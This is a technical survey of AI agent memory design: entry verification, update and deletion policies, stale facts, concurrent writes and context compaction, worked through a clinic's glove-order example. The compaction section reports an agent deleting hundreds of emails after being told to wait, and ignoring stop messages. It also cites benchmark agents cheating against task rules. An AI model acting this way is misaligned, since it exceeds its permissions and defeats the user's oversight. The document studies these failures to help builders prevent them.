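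*Memory Is a Derivation* introduced DerivAudit in September 2026 to test whether memory entries follow from what came before them. The paper applied it to 400 unaltered entries from two memory-writing pipelines, half from LoCoMo conversations and half from HaluMem-Medium. DerivAudit breaks each entry into the parts that must be true for the entry to hold. For example, "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" requires a move, a new job, and evidence that the job was the reason. An entry counts as supported only if every part is supported.

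Two model instances judged each entry twice, first seeing only the passages that the writing model had cited, then also seeing up to 12 others that a keyword search had found in the earlier conversation. A third instance settled disagreements. Human reviewers agreed with 96.0% of the labels in a sample.

Citations alone were not enough to support 42.5% of the LoCoMo entries and 51.0% of the HaluMem entries. The wider history supported about 60% of these, so those entries were right and only their citations were incomplete. The rest, 17% of all LoCoMo entries and 21% of all HaluMem entries, stayed unsupported. A failed citation check is therefore a reason for the clinic to search the mailbox rather than delete the entry.

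A wrong entry can also pass a check against the passages it cites. In one conversation, Tim mentions that he is learning the violin and that he has played the piano for about four months. The entry says he has been learning the violin for about four months, and the mistake was found only by checking the entry against the wider history.

One remedy is to have a second model approve each entry before the system saves it. The researchers tested this with three open-weight models on 391 of the entries, 78 of which were unsupported or contradicted. They gave the checking model either the citations alone, the wider history, or the wider history with a list of every claim in the entry.

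| Checking model | Unsupported entries admitted: citations only | With wider history | With history and list | Valid entries kept (history and list) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 84.6% | 80.8% | 76.9% | 90.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.7% | 76.9% | 59.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% | 89.7% | 88.5% | 97.4% |

Even in the best case, the checker let through 59% of the entries it should have stopped. If 20 of every 100 proposed entries are unsupported, Gemma with the full information would admit about 12 of them along with 75 good ones. The share of bad entries in the store would fall from 20% to about 14%, but the clinic would lose five good entries. None of these models is close to today's best, and a stronger one may well do better, but that would need to be tested. A later section covers checks that ordinary software can make before saving an entry.

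Bad entries are hard to catch partly because their individual details are often accurate. The manager's message mentions gloves, reordering and March, so a checker that goes through "reorders gloves in March" piece by piece can approve each detail and miss the unsupported connection between them. In a separate test on 512 constructed records, checking claim by claim caught 16.5% of unsupported connections with Qwen and none with Gemma. Asking about the entry as a whole caught 60.8% with Qwen and 93.7% with Gemma.

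Scattered evidence makes this worse. When the plausible pieces lay in different parts of the conversation, Qwen caught only 8.6% of the invalid entries when asked about each entry as a whole. When irrelevant passages of the same length replaced the plausible pieces, the checker accepted at most about 10% of the invalid entries, down from 65–88%, so the length of the text did not cause the errors.

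Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem, because they can make the checker reject valid entries. When the researchers asked the checker to confirm four additional true statements about valid entries, Gemma's approval rate dropped from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%, while Qwen's barely changed. A builder who wants to catch the glove error would do better to add one well-chosen question, such as "did this happen, or might it happen?", than a long checklist.

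The study also followed entries through further rounds of extraction and merging. At first, 15.8% of Gemma's entries had changed whether an event was planned, uncertain or real, and by the fourth round 78.1% had. Qwen's rate rose from 12.0% to 92.6%. Other conditions varied between rounds, so the figures don't isolate the effect of rewriting, which a later section covers.

Once a wrong entry is in the store, the model that reads it rarely detects the error. In the controlled test described earlier, a distorted memory did nearly as much harm as a missing one. The researchers also looked at naturally written memories retrieved by search, in a small set of 35 items. When the memory was invalid, Gemma repeated the misinformation every time and Qwen did so in 96.2% of cases. An agent that retrieves the wrong entry "reorders gloves in March" will therefore most likely repeat it to the bookkeeper.

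## Updating, correcting and deleting an entry

On Monday 9 March, the clinic's agent records order 1187 for 40 boxes of gloves at €14.35 each. The total is €574.00, which is above the €500 limit, so the order needs sign-off. On Wednesday evening the practice manager phones the supplier and cuts the order to 30 boxes, but she doesn't tell the agent until Thursday. The total is now €430.50, so the order no longer needs sign-off.

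What the memory store holds on Friday depends on how the agent handles changes. There are three common policies.

Overwriting takes one step. The agent finds the row for order 1187 and replaces 40 with 30. The store stays small and holds only one box count for the order. But the old value is gone, and if there was no warning, this is a silent overwrite. The row looks the same whether the new value is right or wrong. If the agent had misheard "thirty" as "thirteen", the row would hold 13 and nothing else in it would look odd.

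Superseding takes two steps. The agent adds a row with the new value, then marks the old row as no longer current. Careful designs give each row two pairs of dates. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) explains the distinction, which comes from database theory: valid time is when a fact is true in the world, and transaction time is when the database recorded it. For order 1187 the rows would be:

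| Boxes | True from | True until | Recorded | Marked superseded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 March | 11 March | 9 March | 12 March |
| 30 | 11 March | – | 12 March | – |

The second pair of dates becomes useful when someone has to explain a decision. If the bookkeeper set aside €574.00 late on Wednesday, after the phone call, these dates show that she read the record correctly and that the record was a day behind. SQL, the standard database language, has supported this since 2011, though few applications use it.

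Appending adds an event ("12 March: order 1187 cut from 40 boxes to 30, agreed 11 March") and leaves existing entries unchanged. The current quantity isn't stored, so the system has to work it out when a question comes in. APEX-MEM, a system listed in *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026), works this way. Appending can closely resemble superseding. The system in *Mem++* (2026) never deletes a row or changes its text, but it may update the row's status field to show which later row replaced it.

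| Question on Friday | Overwrite | Supersede | Append |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many boxes now? | 30 | 30, the row still open | 30, once code or a model has combined two events |
| How many on Tuesday? | Lost | 40 | 40 |
| Did the order ever need sign-off? | Apparently not | Yes, until Wednesday | Yes, until Wednesday |
| Can a search return the old value as current? | No | Only if it ignores the dates | Yes, unless something filters the events |

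The dates also distinguish a change from a correction, which a single "last updated" field can't do. Suppose the agent typed €14.53 instead of €14.35 on Monday 9 March, and someone notices the error on 16 March. The corrected row should be true from 9 March and recorded on 16 March. If the agent enters the correction as a price change on 16 March, the history will show a price cut that never happened, and the bookkeeper may ask the supplier about it.

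### Why the total should be recomputed

Cutting the order changes the quantity, the total and whether anyone has to sign. An agent that stores all three must update each of them, or the record will contradict itself. If the row has 30 boxes but still has a total of €574.00, the order goes for a sign-off it no longer needs. It is worse if the row has 40 boxes and a total of €430.50, because a €574.00 order then goes through without a signature.

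If the store holds only the quantity and the price, code can work out the rest each time someone asks:

total = quantity × price = 30 × €14.35 = €430.50

needs sign-off = (total > €500) = no

If code recomputes the total, the agent can't forget to update it, but the code still needs the right inputs. If the supplier charges €14.90 a box for orders under 40 boxes, 30 boxes come to €447.00, and recomputing with the old price gives the wrong total. The code also has to use the sign-off limit that applied at the time.

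The clinic should store invoice totals and sign-offs, even though both look like computed values. An invoice may give a total of €574.00 because the supplier missed the change. The clinic should keep that figure as written and compare it with its own calculation. Whether an order needs sign-off can be computed from the numbers, but the manager signing on Tuesday is an event, so the clinic should record it along with the amount she approved. A signature for €574.00 doesn't cover a later increase to 60 boxes.

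### How Mem0 and Zep handle changes

Mem0 used to let a model choose what to do with each new fact. As Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, described it, the system first extracted a candidate fact, such as "order 1187 is for 30 boxes". It then fetched the ten most similar memories and asked GPT-4o mini to pick one of four operations:

- ADD, if no equivalent memory existed
- UPDATE, to extend an existing memory with further detail
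- DELETE, to remove a memory that the new fact contradicted
- NOOP, to change nothing

For order 1187, the model should replace the entry for 40 boxes with one for 30. But the ten similar memories may well include another glove order, 1178, and the model could delete that one instead. It could also treat the clinic's glove order as already on file and select NOOP. The store would still look orderly after either mistake.

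*Does Memory Need Graphs?* (2026) tested a memory system on HaluMem with and without the UPDATE and NOOP operations. Adding them made the stored memories less precise, probably because the model changed entries it should have left alone. The paper still recommends considering both operations. It also notes that systems that only add entries often answer questions better than more elaborate ones.

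Mem0 has since adopted that view. Its release of 14 April 2026 replaced the four operations with a single model call that only adds memories. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that overwriting sometimes erased key parts of the original fact, and deleting sometimes removed things that mattered later. An outside reviewer, zby, checked the open-source code in May and confirmed in *Mem0* (2026) that it now only inserts new memories.

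So Mem0 today would keep both "40 boxes" and "30 boxes". According to Mem0's *Platform*, a migration guide for developers, the search is supposed to rank current information higher. On LongMemEval questions about facts that had changed, the score rose from 79.5 to 93.6, but the release also improved the search, so not all of the gain can be credited to the add-only policy. On BEAM, a benchmark with much longer histories, Mem0 scored only 35.7 for resolving contradictions at one million tokens and 32.5 at ten million, which is too low for keeping an order book.

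"Nothing is overwritten" also applies only to extraction. Developers can still update and delete memories through Mem0's programming interface. Mem0's *Highlights* (2026) describes a consolidation step called "dream", included in some of its plug-ins for coding agents, that merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and prunes old memories. A builder who picks Mem0 for its complete history should check that such a step isn't running. The same page describes an optional ranking feature, off by default, that boosts memories each time a search returns them. If it is turned on, a price that the agent has looked up every week for a year would start with an advantage over the new price that replaced it.

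*Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph in which each link between two things carries a fact and four timestamps, the same two pairs as in the table for order 1187. When a new fact arrives, a model compares it with related facts already in the graph. If it finds a contradiction, the system sets the time the old fact stopped being true to the time the new one became true. The original messages stay in the store, and each fact links back to the ones it came from.

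Zep still works this way, but its documentation, *Facts*, says only that the system "attempts to invalidate" an outdated fact. Zep infers a fact's dates from the message and the time it was sent, and these dates do not establish that the fact is true. For order 1187, a model has to extract "30 boxes", work out that "last night" means 11 March, and recognise that the new fact contradicts the one about 40 boxes. If it misses the contradiction, the graph will hold two open facts about the same order.

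A system can also record the wrong date for when a fact stops being true. Zep announced in its release note *More accurate fact validity dates* that soft deadlines no longer cause a fact to be marked invalid. Before that fix, a remark like "we'd like the gloves by the 20th" could presumably have made an open order look finished on the 20th.

Both products were built for conversation, but a purchase order has a number and named fields, so ordinary code can find the right row without judging similarity or contradiction. Once the model has turned the manager's message into "order 1187, quantity, 30", the same code can close the old row and open the new one. MemStrata, another system in the clinical-agents overview, also uses fixed rules to supersede old entries.

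### Keeping old entries without using them

An old entry that stays in the store can still do harm, because it matches a question about order 1187 just as well as the new one. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, put this in terms of two probabilities. If a search returns the outdated entry with probability ξ, and the model then follows it with probability η, the error rate is at least

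ξ × η

higher than it would be with the old entry hidden. If both were 30%, a figure chosen only for illustration, that would add 9 wrong answers per hundred. When ξη is larger than the benefit of everything else the memory contributes, the agent would do better with no memory at all. (Models sometimes use an old value even with the new one in front of them, so η isn't zero. A later section has the measurements.)

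The experiments show this happening. In the main one, a program had to choose the right tool for each task, and its memory held records of what had worked before. Each run had 160 tasks in four phases. In the full reversal phase, the tool that used to work stopped working, and the program got no notice of the change. A second version ran real tools on real files. A third test used MemoryAgentBench, in which each new fact is explicit in the text and a language model answers questions about it.

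| Memory policy | Reversal, simulated | Reversal, real files | New facts stated outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.309 | 0.298 | – |
| Append-only, everything searchable | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.583 |
| Last write wins | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.890 |
| Clear the memory after failures | 0.796 | 0.771 | 0.580 |
| TEPA | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.890 |

(The figures are shares of tasks or questions with a correct result.)

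After a reversal, both append-only memory and last-write-wins did worse than no memory. The last-write-wins result is surprising because that method is meant to replace old values. However, this version wrote to memory only when a tool had succeeded. Memory kept leading the agent back to the old tool, which kept failing, so there was never a success to record and the old entry stayed in place.

TEPA also learns from failures. It files each entry under a key, such as the type of task, and counts how often later evidence supports it (s) or contradicts it (f). Its estimate that the entry still holds is

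q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA moves an entry to an archive excluded from ordinary searches once the entry has at least five observations and its q falls below 0.3. This rule alone would be slow, because an entry with 40 successes would need 95 failures before q dropped below 0.3. TEPA therefore also retires an entry if its recent success rate falls below 0.34. Most of TEPA's remaining errors came in the first few tasks after the change, before it had recorded enough failures to retire an entry. Without the retirement step, its score fell to 0.211.

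TEPA scored 0.950 under narrow conditions. In the reversal tests, fixed programs stood in for the language model, and every entry had a correct key. When Zhou and colleagues scrambled 20% of the keys, TEPA's score dropped to 0.777. In a test with changing user preferences, the best version of TEPA did no better overall than using no memory. On the longest MemoryAgentBench texts, it got nothing right, while append-only memory got 35% right.

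The last column of the table matters most for the clinic, and last-write-wins and TEPA tied there. A change to an order normally arrives as a statement ("make it 30"), so replacing the value under the right key is enough. Superseding should give the same current answer and also keep the old value, 40, if the agent's ordinary searches return only open rows. Failure-counting is more useful for lessons such as "this supplier answers faster by phone", because nobody tells the agent when they stop being true.

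### Changes that nobody announces

Some exact values change without the agent being told. A supplier may raise a price in its online catalogue, or a colleague may cancel an order by phone and forget to mention it. None of the update policies can correct the entry, because the agent has received no message to act on. The entry still matches its source text, but it is out of date.

Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, tested this with 787 tasks in simulated payment, messaging, music and other apps. Each task came up six times, and after the third the researchers changed the underlying database without telling the agent. In one example, an agent looks up whose phone number it has been given, pays that person back for dinner and remembers the recipient. The number then passes to someone else, and the next payment goes to a stranger.

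On the 700 tasks with written checks, an agent with ordinary searchable memory succeeded 83.4% of the time in the later rounds if nothing changed, and 18.4% if something did. An agent with no memory succeeded 68.9% of the time after the change. The agent with memory gave the outdated answer in all 1,260 cases where it had solved the question before the change. It also carried out 143 actions on the wrong target, such as paying the wrong person, compared with one for the agent without memory.

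Their remedy is to store each note with a derivation certificate, a short list of the facts it depended on and a way to look each one up again. Suppose the agent's note is "reorder gloves from the usual supplier at €14.35". Its certificate could hold two checks:

- the catalogue still lists this product under the same number
- its price is still €14.35

Before the agent uses the note, code repeats both lookups. If the results match the stored ones, the agent can use the note. If either differs, the agent ignores the note and works out the task from scratch. The lookups take little compute because they need no model calls.

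With certificates, success after the change was 70.6%, about the same as with no memory, but each success cost 25.7% less. Wrong-target actions fell from 143 to one. In 3,271 checks, the system never rejected a good note because unrelated data had changed. When nothing changed, the success rate was slightly lower, 80.7% instead of 83.4%, which Ren and Zhang attribute to other parts of their set-up, such as discarding valid notes after a task had run out of time.

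Certificates have limits that matter to a bookkeeper. Ren and Zhang wrote the checks for those 700 tasks by hand. When a model wrote them for 87 unfamiliar tasks, success after the change was 55.9%, against 55.2% with no memory, though again at lower cost. To save effort, some certificates check only the top few items in a ranking, so they can miss an item that rises from lower down. If an answer depends on every input, checking them all takes as much work as starting again. The clinic's monthly spending on gloves is one such answer, which is one more reason to recompute it.

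A certificate also needs a source to check against. If the supplier agreed to a price over the phone and never put it online, no program can check the price, so the agent has to ask.

### Two agents writing at once

Suppose two sessions of the clinic's agent are running on Thursday morning. At 10:00 both read order 1187, which lists 40 boxes for delivery on 16 March. The first session is handling the manager's message and changes the quantity to 30 boxes at 10:01. The second is handling an email from the supplier, who has moved the delivery to 20 March. At 10:03 the second session saves its copy of the whole record, with the new date but the old quantity of 40 boxes.

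The order is back to €574.00. Both sessions followed their instructions and neither received an error, but the manager's change is gone. Database engineers call this a lost update. Agents are probably more prone to it than ordinary programs, because a model may spend minutes reading and reasoning between looking at a record and saving it.

Hendrickson's *No AI memory benchmark tests what actually breaks* describes the same failure and argues that it is hard to diagnose. An agent that later reports 40 boxes is quoting the store accurately, so a check that compares its answer with the stored record will pass. He proposes measuring two things over a week or so of agent activity: how many stored values changed without a user asking, and for how many of those changes the system can show the time, the cause and the previous value. Hendrickson has built a memory system, Neotoma, around version history.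 His claim that Mem0 and Zep merge or replace old memories doesn't match Zep, which stores dated facts, or Mem0's current extraction method. But the two measures are good, and a builder can run the test with an afternoon's work and a week's wait.

Wang (2026), in *TOKI*, writes that agent memories settle conflicts in one of four ways: the latest write wins, the system weighs the evidence, it waits for confirmation, or it follows a rule specific to that kind of fact. Wang complains that none of the production systems' makers say what happens when two writes overlap, although database makers have long specified this.

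The usual fix comes from databases and needs no AI. Each record has a version number, and a session must give the version it read when it saves. The first session read version 3 and saves, which makes it version 4. The second also read version 3, so the database rejects its save, and the harness has the agent read the record again. This time the agent sees 30 boxes and changes only the date. Saving single fields instead of whole records also helps, because a new date and a new quantity don't conflict.

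An append-only store doesn't prevent the problem by itself. If the second session appends "order 1187: 40 boxes, delivery 20 March", the latest entry is wrong, but the entry for 30 boxes is still there, so somebody can find out what happened. If two people really have given different quantities, a version number can't show which is right, so the agent should ask.

### Deleting an entry and its copies

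Sometimes the clinic has to erase information completely, for example when the patient whose name came in with a forwarded email chain asks for it to be removed. Marking the entry as superseded isn't enough, because the history kept for audits still contains the name. Deleting the email may not be enough either, because a model may already have copied the name into a summary.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured how often an agent can still reveal deleted information. They planted made-up codes, such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829", in long chat histories and had a model summarize each session as key facts. Then they deleted the codes in various ways and tried to get the agent to reveal them. When they removed a code only from the original text, the agent could still produce it from the summaries in 21% of cases with one model and 22% with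 another, about as often as when they deleted nothing (21% and 20%).

Three methods each brought the rate to zero: rewriting the summaries from the cleaned text, deleting the code from every layer, and replacing it everywhere with a marker showing that something had been removed. Any of them worked as long as it reached the summaries. The deletion test covered only 50 histories and looked for exact copies of an invented code. A real name or illness can survive in other words ("the patient with the latex allergy"), which a search for exact matches would miss, so zero is probably too optimistic for real data.

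The rate was only about 20% because the summaries had usually dropped the code already. In the larger part of the study, condensing the history into key facts cut the rate at which one model revealed the codes from 73% to 29%. This is good for privacy, but condensing could also drop order numbers from an order book, because they look much like those codes.

To clean up summaries, the system has to know which ones used the deleted text. Zep's links from facts to their sources help with this. According to Zep (2026), when a developer deletes a source message, the system removes a fact only if no other message supports it. If a supplier confirmed order 1187 in three emails and the developer deletes one, the system keeps the fact that the order was confirmed.

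Zep describes two gaps in deletion. First, when a message is deleted, Zep doesn't rewrite the summaries of people, companies or products that other messages also mention, and its *Deleting data from the graph* warns that the deleted information may still be in them. Chen and colleagues found the same gap. Second, facts that the deleted message had invalidated stay invalidated. Suppose the supplier sends "order 1187 is cancelled" by mistake, and the clinic deletes that email to undo the damage. The cancellation disappears, but the fact that the clinic has ordered 30 boxes remains marked as no longer true, so the store has no current order. It is better to keep a mistaken message on file and add a correction.

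The clinic does need to delete the patient's name from the email, every entry and summary made from that email, the search index and eventually the backups. A dated marker in place of the name is better than a gap because it lets an auditor see that someone removed text and when. The purchase order can stay as it is, as long as none of its fields contain the name.

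## Summarising the history when the context fills up

The clinic's agent works from its context window as well as its memory store. The window holds the manager's instructions, the supplier's emails and the results of every tool call. When the window fills up, compaction replaces most of this history, usually with a summary that a model writes.

### How coding agents compact

Compaction matters most in coding agents, which can work on one task for hours. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) examined Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode and found that all four follow much the same steps.

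The harness counts the tokens in use and starts a compaction when they pass a threshold, for instance 95% of the context window. According to UK AISI's *Compaction*, the default is 90% in Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. Inspect can also warn the model beforehand to save things to memory. Some developers set the threshold lower because a model's answers get worse as its context grows. Some harnesses first try a step that uses less compute. Claude Code shortens large tool outputs, and OpenCode can remove old ones.

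Next, the harness sends the history to the model with a fixed prompt. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reprints two of these prompts. Anthropic's default asks for anything that would help the model continue the task, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, uses a prompt called Pi, which has fixed headings for goals, progress and next steps, among others. Another heading is for constraints and preferences, which Anthropic's prompt doesn't mention. Developers can replace Anthropic's prompt with their own, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*.

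The new context begins with the unchanged system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness puts before every call. The summary follows, and the harness may also keep the last few turns word for word. According to Anthropic, Claude Code reloads the project's main instruction file, CLAUDE.md, and re-reads up to five of the files the agent has worked on. If one of those files is longer than 5,000 tokens, the agent gets only its location.

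Everything else drops out of the model's view, including the manager's earlier messages, the full text of emails and the agent's own reasoning. The harness often keeps the whole transcript on disk, but the next compaction uses only the previous summary and whatever has happened since, because summarising the full history again is slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that having Claude Fable 5 condense 800,000 tokens of history into 100,000 costs about $13 and takes at least 26 minutes. An agent that made a fresh summary for every request would spend that much money and time on each one.

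The builder can't always see what a compaction removed. OpenAI returns the compacted history as an encrypted item that isn't meant for people to read. A clinic that uses this feature can't search the item for "€500" to check whether the sign-off rule is still there.

Summaries also hardly grow with the history. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models summarise histories of different lengths. The summary was nearly half as long as the original at 2,000 tokens, but only about 3% as long at 96,000. Asking for a "very detailed" summary instead of a "concise" one made little difference. When the same model summarised the same history ten times, the summaries varied in length and content, generally more so for longer histories. The models were fairly small and are now old, so a current one may follow length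 instructions better. If it doesn't, its summary of the clinic's busiest month will be about as long as its summary of a quiet week.

### Why some loss is unavoidable

Suppose the manager wrote either "go ahead with 1187" or "let me think about 1187" on Tuesday, and the model would have summarised either message as "Order 1187, 40 boxes of gloves, discussed with the manager." On Friday the bookkeeper asks whether the manager approved the order. The agent sees the same text whichever message the manager sent, so it is equally likely to answer "yes" in both cases and can't be reliably right in both.

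*KVMEM* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of this argument. If two different histories lead to the same summary, a model with only the summary can't answer any question about how they differ. Such pairs have to exist, because there are far more possible histories of 100,000 tokens than possible summaries of 3,000 tokens. Most of the differences will never matter, but the model has to decide which ones to discard before it knows what people will ask.

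Information theory treats this as a trade-off between rate and distortion. Here the rate is the space the summary takes up, and the distortion is how much worse the agent's later answers are because it has only the summary. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, use a standard result to put a floor under the errors. If an answer contains H bits of information, the summary holds B bits, and there are N possible answers, then

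probability of a wrong answer ≥ (H − B − 1) / log₂ N

Say an auditor asks for a list of which of last year's 5,000 orders the manager signed, and each order was as likely as not to have a signature. The answer contains 5,000 bits, and there are 2^5000 possible lists. With a summary of 2,000 bits, the agent will get the list wrong at least 60% of the time. (It would really be almost always, since the bound is loose.)

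Answering an auditor's question about whether order 1187 was signed takes one bit. If the question were known in advance, a model could keep that bit and discard the rest. Otherwise it has to keep all 5,000, because each of the 2^5000 possible patterns of signatures needs its own summary. Colaco and Lahjouji's estimate is therefore too low for an order book. They equate the extra memory needed when the question is unknown with the uncertainty in the question itself, which here is only about 12 bits. Tirmazi and colleagues have a better method. They prove that the smallest sufficient summary is as long as the shortest message that works in a game where one player sees the history and sends a single message, and the other has to answer a question that arrives afterwards.

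Still, 5,000 bits is only 625 bytes, about a paragraph of text, so in principle even a short summary has room for every signature. In practice, models fall far short of this limit. Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 items into a context and told Anthropic's compaction service that they would later ask only whether a given item was on the list. When they did, the answers were hardly better than guesses. A Bloom filter, a decades-old data structure for such questions, made far fewer errors in the same amount of space. Some loss is therefore unavoidable, but ordinary software could have kept most of what a clinic would lose.

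### Good scores and missing rules

All this suggests that agents will do worse after a compaction. In October 2026, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested this on long tasks in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. They ran every agent in the OpenCode harness, so that only the model and the compaction differed. Three of the models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) have context windows of about a million tokens, and GPT-5.3-Codex has one of 400,000.

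The agents worked on three benchmarks. In PaperBench, they had to write code that reproduces a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, they got a program that they could run but not read, together with its documentation, and had to write a new program that behaves the same way. In PostTrainBench, they had ten hours and one graphics processor to improve a small language model. The researchers compared five methods:

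- The agent's own model writes the summary, which is the default in most harnesses.
- The harness also clears old tool outputs as the work goes on.
- The harness saves the full history to a file before the summary replaces it, and the summary says where the file is.
- The harness removes the model's earlier reasoning before the summary.
- A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes the summary.

They also varied the threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, GPT-5.4 compacted its history about 15 times per run and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times. At the highest setting, each model did so at most twice.

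The compaction threshold made no measurable difference to the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.3-Codex scored only 0.38 on PaperBench with the lowest threshold, compared with about 0.60 with thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more. Gemini rarely compacted, so its scores are weak evidence about the threshold's effect, and the PostTrainBench scores varied too much to draw a conclusion.

None of the other four methods beat the default, and some lowered scores. When Haiku wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's PaperBench score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18, while Opus 4.6's stayed about the same. Removing the reasoning also lowered GPT-5.4's score to 0.43 but didn't hurt the other two models. A builder who wants to save money on summaries should therefore test the cheaper method with the model the agent will use. The experiment was small, with three papers, two programs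 and two runs per setting, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

ProgramBench also gives the agent three rules against cheating: it must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. The rules appear once, in the first message. Salle and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 check each summary for them. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. Rules went missing even though OpenCode's summary prompt explicitly asks for constraints that should persist.

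| Model | Rules missing per summary (of 3) | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

Losses add up because each summary builds on the last, and nothing restores a lost rule. The Knowledge Objects experiment, covered in a later section, found a similar effect with facts. But part of the rise probably comes from the mix of models. Opus 4.6 compacted least often, so the averages for late summaries come mostly from the two GPT models, which lost more rules from the start. The judge seems reliable, since a person who labelled 110 summaries without seeing its verdicts mostly agreed with it. Where they differed, the judge had usually been too lenient.

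The agent can score highly even when its summary omits rules, because its work and the rules are stored in different places. The half-finished program is on disk, so if the summary omits how a function works, the agent can open the file and check. The rules existed only in the context, so the agent can't reread one that the summary leaves out. The score doesn't reveal the loss because it counts the tests that the new program passes, and a program written without the internet rule in context can pass just as many. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and the agent can continue without a rule even though it needs the rule to do the task correctly.

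They tested whether losing the rules caused agents to cheat, but the cheating in their runs began before the first compaction. The experiment shows that rules disappear, but it doesn't show that agents then break them.

Real users give instructions throughout a session, so Salle and colleagues also examined 44 recorded coding sessions from the SWE-chat collection. They extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction and checked whether the next summary contained them. The summaries kept 81% of them. They omitted 6.2% of users' specifications of what to build, 35.9% of instructions on how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of instructions on what to leave alone. With a judge from another company, the overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%, so the exact figures depend somewhat on the judge.

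The clinic can expect the same pattern. "Order 40 boxes of gloves" is a specification, and the order is still in the database even if the summary drops it. "Get my sign-off above €500" is an instruction on how to work, and if the manager only typed it into the chat, it isn't stored anywhere else.

### When an agent emptied an inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. The agent deleted hundreds of emails anyway, according to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. In her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), Yue said the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered a compaction. "During the compaction, it lost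 my original instruction," she wrote.

This diagnosis is Yue's own, and she wasn't sure of all of it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that when someone suggested other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted every such instruction she could find but might have missed one. Screenshots also show the agent continuing while she typed "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW". Compaction can't explain why it ignored those messages, because they were new.

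Wang and colleagues based an experiment on the incident. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b an inbox, tools to read and delete emails, and nearly the same instruction. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it with OpenClaw's prompt, and a scripted message such as "continue" followed. The agent never deleted anything before the compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without permission afterwards.

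The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was lost (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it was kept (8%). When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after each compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, so the agent could still break the instruction when it was in the context.

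### How often constraints survive

The often-repeated figure that only 17% of user constraints survive compaction comes from the same paper. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 constraints like "show me the draft before sending anything" and placed each one in the first message of long histories, most of them about 100,000 tokens. The histories came from ordinary chats, agents using tools and long research tasks. After one compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether the constraint was still in the text. Its judgments matched a human annotator's on all 50 examples used to check it.

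The 17% is an average over very different methods. Keeping only the last five turns preserved practically none of the constraints, since they were in the first message. A program that deletes words it rates as unimportant also preserved practically none. Among the models, GPT-5.4-mini did best, but its results ranged from 6.7% of the constraints in one kind of history to 98% in another.

The histories were also artificial. To reach the required length, the researchers joined separate conversations, more than a hundred for the ordinary chats, and then added a constraint unrelated to most of the text. A model might reasonably treat it as left over from an earlier task. The team therefore ran a second test on 126 constraints that were already in the bug reports given to coding agents. No method kept more than 28.6% of those, so the artificial histories can't fully explain the losses.

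That is still far from the 81% that Salle and colleagues found in real sessions. The gap is probably mostly due to the model. Most of the summaries in the 17% study came from open-weight models that were modest even then, while the SWE-chat sessions ran in Claude Code. On the ProgramBench rules, with the same harness and prompt for every model, Opus 4.6 kept 83% and GPT-5.3-Codex 9%. None of these models is current, so a builder should measure the one they plan to use. A simple test is to put ten rules into a long history, trigger a compaction and count how many remain in the summary.

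Wang and colleagues also found that constraints survived more often in shorter histories, about 90% of the time at 10,000 tokens in one kind of history. In most cases, they also survived more often when they came late, close to the instruction to summarise. Repeating a constraint or introducing it with "This is an important constraint" helped too. But with the best of the open-weight set-ups, the emphasis raised retention from 24% to 38%, so most constraints still disappeared.

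### Keeping the €500 rule through a compaction

Suppose the manager typed the €500 rule into the chat in January, and the agent has compacted its history several times since. The agent is now about to send order 1187, for €574.00, to the supplier.

The most obvious remedy is to use the summary prompt to tell the model to include the rule. OpenCode's prompt already has a similar instruction, with the results above. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt telling the model to state every lasting constraint explicitly. More constraints survived, but still fewer than 40% in the ordinary chats.

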